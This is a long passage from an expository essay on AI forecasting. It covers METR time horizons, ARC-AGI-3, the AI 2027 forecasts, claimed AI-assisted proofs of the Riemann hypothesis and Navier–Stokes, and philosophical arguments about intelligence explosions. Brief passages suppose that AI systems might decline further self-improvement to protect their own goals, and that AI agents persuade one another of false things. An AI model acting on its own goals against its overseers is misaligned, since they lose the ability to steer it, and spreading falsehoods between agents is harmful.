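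A more basic problem is that computing power can grow without a matching growth in ability. A chess program from 1990 would play better on a computer a million times faster, but it still couldn't read a newspaper. Chalmers thought the history of AI showed that software was the bottleneck, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The neuroscientist David Linden made a similar point about Kurzweil's scanners. He thought data about the brain might grow exponentially while insight into it grew only linearly, as happened in genetics, where sequencing became vastly cheaper but understanding advanced slowly.

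Both sides have since turned out to be partly wrong. Kurzweil expected researchers to scan a brain in detail and copy it, but they built modern AI by training neural networks on ever more data with ever more computing power. AI systems became more capable as they did so, and computing power mattered more than Kurzweil's critics had expected.

### The dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, reasoning that once AIs designed computer chips, each doubling in speed would halve the time needed for the next. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later gave up the date and the hardware argument. The period Vinge predicted runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's date for a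 machine passing the Turing test is three years away.

Three of these five predictions have failed and none has yet come true. Chalmers thought that many of the old predictions were reasonable when people made them, and that their failure should make us less confident in new ones that also look reasonable. This seems to me a good reason for wider error bars. But it can't show that human-level AI is far away, because the record of past failures would be the same if human-level AI arrived next year.

 

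Early forecasters had hardware trends and a few impressive demonstrations, but no measure of how far machines had progressed. Forecasters now have direct measurements of what AI can do, and much of the argument over whether human-level AI will be built soon is about how much to trust those measurements.

### METR's time horizons

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, publishes the measurement that forecasters cite most. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then have an AI attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

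chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80 per cent chance on a three-hour task. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for 12 hours, or that anyone can safely hand it a 12-hour job.

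In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old tasks.

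By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It needs some tasks that an AI fails to estimate the AI's horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee reports that the confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that spring, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less. METR now treats any value above 16 hours on this task set as unreliable. The last clearly reliable estimate is probably the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4.

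In November 2026, METR replaced the old task set with one that adds much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did badly on the part of the update that no program can mark automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

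### What a time horizon leaves out

William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the rise between GPT-4 and o1 less impressive than it looks on the chart, but it doesn't diminish the gains since, because outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed.

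In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. They rarely involve other agents or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. A biased sample would affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should have, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because models could improve quickly at tidy tasks but slowly at messy ones.

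Ramez Naam tested this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside the AI companies. He found that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations in the style of METR's chart give tasks 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some gap was predictable, because an expert working on familiar code can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but this gap is far larger, and Naam finds that it is widening.

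OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) is more encouraging for people who expect rapid progress. It estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate at least doubled in seven months. Progress has been slower at the 80 per cent success rate that Naam uses. An employer who wants to replace a skilled person needs a rate closer to Naam's across the whole job. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

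### ARC-AGI-3 and the sceptics

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can cope with something new. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored below 1 per cent. On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

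Both scores came from the same model, but with different harnesses, the software that passes a model information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Better handling of memory therefore raised the score by 37 points, which suggests that some of what looks like a lack of intelligence is a lack of supporting software that engineers can supply. The 99.9 shows what an existing system can do, while the 62.7 is the score to use when comparing the model with its rivals. The foundation does not claim that either score makes Astra human-level AI.

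Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still says that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that they learn mostly from text and so lack a working model of the physical world, which they would need to predict the effects of their actions. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes that the models are unreliable, especially that they invent facts and make strange mistakes in situations unlike their training data. In September he disputed that Astra was AGI.

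Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against any simple version of LeCun's argument, though a small game is much simpler than driving on a road. Even if LeCun is right, he objects to one method of building AI and is trying another himself. The recent evidence supports Marcus more, because the useless test designs and the uneven results at OpenAI are the sort of failure he describes. Neither can show from present failures how long they will last, and ARC-AGI-3 went unbeaten for six months.

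### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The group has since moved its forecasts later, then earlier again.

Its forecasts concern three milestones. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only this third milestone implies human-level AI in the full sense.

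At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating from time horizons has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

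After METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

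The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extend the same few months of data, much of it from one company. The forecasters also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they have moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. The forecasters themselves give human-level AI only about even odds of arriving before 2028, with estimates for top-expert-dominating AI that run from 35 to 65 per cent.

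Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

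In July, the community forecast on the site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The later milestone requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a highly intelligent AI that could not handle physical objects would not meet it.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

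| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company prefers to the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
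| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI, including robotic skill | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

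AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In the 2016 survey, 29 per cent called this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chances about even, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Because the question assumed that AI could do the research, the half who answered "unlikely" were doubting that an explosion would follow.

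## The second claim: machines can go far beyond human ability

Machines could match people at everything and still get no further, if human ability were close to the most that any mind could achieve.

### Why human ability might not be a ceiling

The human brain has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth, run on about 20 watts and grow from whatever food is available. A data centre has none of these limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, also compared the speeds of neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and optical signals between processors travel more than a million times faster.

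A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as we do, since the brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. But in evolutionary terms, people started building civilizations almost as soon as they were clever enough to, so it would be quite a coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed were also the maximum that physics allows.

### The advantages of digital minds

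Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that an AI gets from running on a computer, all of which grow with computing power. It can take in information very quickly; current models read several books in seconds. It can think faster, or about more things at once, and hold far more in its working memory. It can move to a better computer. People can copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn afterwards.

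Copying probably matters most. A surgeon needs well over a decade of training, and when she retires, the hospital has to train someone else. If an AI had learned as much, its owner could copy it to every available machine the same day. Copies of the same neural network can also pool their learning by averaging the changes that experience makes to the numbers inside them. The surgeon has to describe what she knows, and the student may misunderstand. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of another agent's experience isn't always enough to learn how to act.

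Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware, which the brain resembles, could use less energy than digital hardware. Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning at Cambridge, argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this limit may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our abstractions anyway, but nobody knows whether it gives them enough.

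Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would finish four years of doctoral work in about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

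Once human-level AI exists, making it faster or more numerous mostly requires buying more computers. Quality is harder to argue for. Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Bostrom answered that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, because fast or numerous minds could do the research needed to design a better one. This is plausible for minds at our level because people, unlike dogs, can do AI research.

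### How high Google DeepMind sets the bar

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching skilled people. Their bar for superintelligence ("ASI") is much higher than most. On virtually all tasks, it would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would also have to be at least ten times faster. They chose 2010 because experts with future technology could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer.

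The report also estimates how fast effective compute is growing. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold, so that each year's methods need a third as much computing for the same result. These multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 times a year and stress that each factor is uncertain. Ten years at that rate would give a ten-billion-fold increase, so companies could run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

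Spending is the factor least likely to keep growing this fast. A company that spent $10 billion this year and raised its spending 2.5-fold annually would be spending about $95 trillion in ten years, most of what the world economy now produces. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stays flat. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in a decade.

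Even if effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI won't necessarily become ten times more able each year. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds five points to a test score, the score rises by only five points a year. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be either of these or anything in between. And a company that uses its extra computing to run more copies of a model doesn't make any single copy more able.

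### Four routes and what could block them

The most familiar route to superintelligence is to keep making models larger and training them on more data. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, and models that train on the output of other models can get worse. Better simulations might solve the data problem by letting AI systems learn from their own experience. More computing power also has limited benefit unless the methods improve too. Even in chess, a program that searches more moves gains little without a good way to judge which moves deserve attention.

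New kinds of system could get round such limits. Today's models mostly stop learning once their training ends, and they struggle with very long tasks. Researchers are working on both problems, and Genewein and colleagues think some improvements of this kind will be needed even to reach human-level AI. More radical inventions might bring larger gains, but nobody can forecast them. A company is most likely to search hard for such inventions when its existing methods stop working.

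The third route is to organize many human-level AIs into something like a company or a research field. An AI chief executive could talk to practically every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management. But human organizations benefit from the variety of their people as well as the number, and it's unclear how much variety a thousand copies of one model have. If the copies all share a blind spot, they will all miss the same error when they check a calculation. AI agents can also persuade one another of false things.

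The remaining route is AI that improves AI. It could speed up all the others, but it may stall if nobody can judge quickly enough which changes are improvements.

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which route will work. A hard obstacle on one route would not rule out superintelligence, because progress on the others could continue. An obstacle shared by several routes, such as a lack of money or of reliable ways to test results, would be more serious.

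### Is intelligence one thing?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator excels at arithmetic. In a related objection the same year, the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, argued that intelligence is always specialized for a body and an environment. He asked how long a human brain would survive in an octopus's body.

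One reply is to construct a single scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed this one in 2007:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward an agent can expect to earn on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum includes every task a computer could simulate, and simpler tasks count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. Hutter had already defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, but designers can build agents that come closer to it, so the theory leaves machines a great deal of room to improve.

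This only partly answers Kelly. The scale gives weight to countless tasks that nobody cares about, and the value of K depends on the programming language used to describe the task. Someone who chose other weights could rank the same two agents in the opposite order.

A simpler reply to Kelly is that a machine could surpass us even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Suppose a person scores 8 at writing and 5 at carpentry. If a machine scores 10 and 3, which of them is more intelligent depends on how much you value carpentry. If it scores 10 and 9, it is more intelligent however you weigh the two skills. A superintelligence would be like the second machine. It would only have to surpass us in the domains people care about, so it wouldn't need to be able to control an octopus's body. Kelly's argument is a good reason not to call today's uneven systems "smarter than us", but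 it doesn't show that a machine couldn't surpass us in all of those domains.

### Human achievement is collective

Chollet also argued that most of our intelligence lies in our civilization rather than in our brains. Someone raised without language, schools or tools would achieve very little, however good their brain was. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes this argument more precise by distinguishing intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with tools and other aids. Human intelligence has barely changed over historical time, while human techne has improved enormously. If machines have to surpass our techne, Jebari and Lundborg expect the transition to be prolonged rather than explosive, and think human organizations could control AI.

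This is a strong objection to the idea that a single, isolated program could overtake the human race, but it has less force against a collective of AIs. Language models already start with much of what civilization has written down, and they can use our software and instruments. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIs can add to this stock by leaving proofs, tools and notes for later models to learn from. Their standard for superintelligence also takes the collective nature of human achievement into account, because they compare it with tens of thousands of cooperating experts. Jebari and Lundborg may well be right that surpassing that standard will take a long time, but this doesn't show that it is impossible.

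### Problems that stay hard for everyone

Some problems remain hard or impossible to solve, however intelligent the solver. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only 20 days.

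Genewein and colleagues accept all of this, and add physical limits on computing, experiments and manufacturing. They reply that many of the mathematical limits concern the worst case, and that good approximations are often enough in practice. Some of these limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations, produced with AI, of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. If one is correct, those problems are easier than most experts believed, though they could still be very hard.

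More importantly, these limits also apply to people, and we can be far below them. Nobody has built a program that plays chess perfectly, but the best programs beat every human. At noughts and crosses, however, a careful child could draw with a superintelligence. How far machines can surpass us therefore depends on the task, and we can't tell from general limits whether they could, for example, cure ageing.

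### What the 2026 mathematics results show

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that machines can outdo people at hard intellectual work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. No human could check a proof of that length, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

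A computer check can still mislead if the code proves the wrong statement or the checker has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, addresses both problems. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

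The communities certified the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. According to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check of 175,187 modules of the code and the axioms behind the theorems. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct.

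The classical proof is therefore about as secure as a computer can make it, but no human fully understands it, according to James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could have its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

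OpenAI's claim to have solved another of Clay's problems is less secure. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had proved that one can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, a combined running time of roughly a century, so the number of agents may explain as much of the success as the quality of any one agent.

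OpenAI claims to have proved two of the statements that Clay would accept as a solution. Both allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, so the proof could meet the terms of the prize without settling whether a fluid can break down with no such force. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, but UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that people have not yet verified it as confidently as the Riemann proof.

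Mathematicians have also argued about where the proof came from. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began its effort after hearing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) describes rumours about the proof's origins and says OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves, but not whether the proof is correct.

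In October OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when we realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. He may be right about mathematics, although a human, Alpöge, steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude "outpaced" him, as he put it. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof works, which lets a model practise thousands of times with feedback. Nobody can check a foreign policy or a hospital plan that way. The results are good evidence that machines can exceed human ability, but much weaker evidence that they will soon do so in everything else.

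### Has superintelligence already arrived?

On 22 November, in a conversation on X about the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

Yann LeCun replied sarcastically, "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions. He repeated his point about the teenage learner driver and added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes users who answered that the teenager had already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry customers. The first answer doesn't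 meet LeCun's objection, because 17 years is about 150,000 hours and LeCun says Musk's companies have billions of hours of driving data.

Much of this argument depends on how superintelligence is defined. If outdoing everyone at one intellectual task were enough, superintelligence would have arrived in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Outlook India reports that Mark Zuckerberg defines it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". By that standard, Musk is wrong if an eight-year-old can do even one thing better than AI. A definition restricted to cognitive tasks would make LeCun's robots less relevant, but Musk would still be wrong, because systems with the weaknesses that METR and OpenAI found do not greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains, let alone meet DeepMind's standard.

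### Steady progress may be enough

The economist Noah Smith asks on his blog Noahpinion why it matters so much whether an intelligence explosion happens. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had solved, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within "a fairly small number of years" even if it only keeps improving at its present rate, and he thinks it will master robotics too.

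Smith's argument depends on the present rate of progress continuing. By DeepMind's figures, if spending on hardware stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. Progress might then slow unless AI's contribution to research made up the difference. Smith also generalizes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check, to fields where they aren't. Still, he assumes much less than believers in an intelligence explosion do. Even at half the present rate, machines could surpass us in most fields within the lifetime of people now at school.

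Even steady progress might not feel steady. Smith observes that people usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity then jumps wherever they use it. For example, an AI that gets one call in five wrong is useless to a call centre, but one that gets one in a thousand wrong might take over most of the work within a year. Smith expects each new invention to produce many "little local Singularities" of this kind.

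He also doubts that slowing AI down would help if an explosion were possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, he says, but once the explosion began, alignment research would immediately fall behind. He thinks a slowdown makes more sense if progress is steady, because safety work could then catch up. He dismisses the extra five years too quickly, though, because researchers could use them to improve the goals of the systems that would start the explosion.

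## The third claim: AI that improves AI sets off an intelligence explosion

Steady progress might take decades to make machines more intelligent than humans. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect this to happen much faster through the loop I. J. Good described in 1965, in which AI improves AI. David Chalmers worked out what Good's argument assumes in a 2010 article. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls that article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

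### Good's argument with its premises written out

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. Before long, people will build AI, absent defeaters.
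2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three are true, AI++ is coming unless something stops it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would be reasonable. So someone could accept the whole argument and still not expect superintelligence until the 2200s.

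A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

The step from AI to AI+ requires that people build AI by a method they can improve to produce greater intelligence. Not every method qualifies. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at reproduction will not give them a genius. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same limit, because improving the process only makes the copy more faithful. But programs and learning methods can nearly always be improved. AI companies now train their systems and have spent years finding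 better ways to do it, so this premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's idea. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it will be a better designer than they were, so it should be able to build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the newest machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

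This works only if an increase in a designer's intelligence brings at least as large an increase in its ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. His argument requires it to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that believers treat human intelligence as a critical threshold for no good reason. But the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require human intelligence to be special, except that humans currently design AI. Chalmers allows that a system well below human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself.

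### When each gain buys a smaller one

The proportionality thesis could easily be false, and this is the gap in Good's reasoning. If each gain is half the size of the last, as in an example Chalmers gives, the machines never get far beyond us. Gains could also shrink more slowly, say from 10 per cent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, with each gain equal to 10 per cent divided by the number of the step. Intelligence would then rise without limit, but doubling it would take more than 600 generations.

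Chalmers replies that a 10 per cent gain is likely to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He gives the example of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to invent the computer. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

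In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects this example for two reasons. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Large returns then are little evidence of large returns after fifty rounds of improvement. Second, the example treats intelligence and the ability to design as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Both objections seem right to me, and they leave the proportionality thesis with hardly any evidence, though they don't show that it is false.

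Whether intelligence seems to explode also depends on how it is measured. Machines that score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale would score 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic version of it. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that rises with it. A machine that wrote ever better programs might get much better at science but hardly any wiser. The argument would still extend to wisdom if that machine could build something wise.

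Even if intelligence soon levelled off, speed might not, and Chalmers thinks a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He also considers the idea behind Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction, that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next, and adds a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to every round. If the first round took two years, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond ours before they reach a physical limit. Both scenarios depend on the generation time, the time each round takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as a neglected part of the problem.

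### Machines that could improve themselves but don't

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. People might decide that superintelligence would be bad and prohibit the research. The machines might also decline to continue it. An AI that cared about its own goals would have to consider whether a more intelligent successor would share them, just as people worry about whether AI will share theirs.

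When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because doing so would probably let a foreign power get there first. People make the same argument today against pausing AI development.

Chalmers accepts that a single machine would be enough to set off the explosion if it badly wanted to build better machines and was the first AI+. If it arrived later, other machines at the same level might be able to control it.

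### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, asked how fast a system would be improving at any given moment. He answered with a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. If a laboratory doubles its effort, it makes progress twice as fast, unless the next improvement is also twice as hard, in which case its pace doesn't change.

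While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and pay them. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows at a fixed percentage rate, which could be slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence makes each further unit half as hard to gain. In his model, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months, so the first seven months are a poor guide to the rest.

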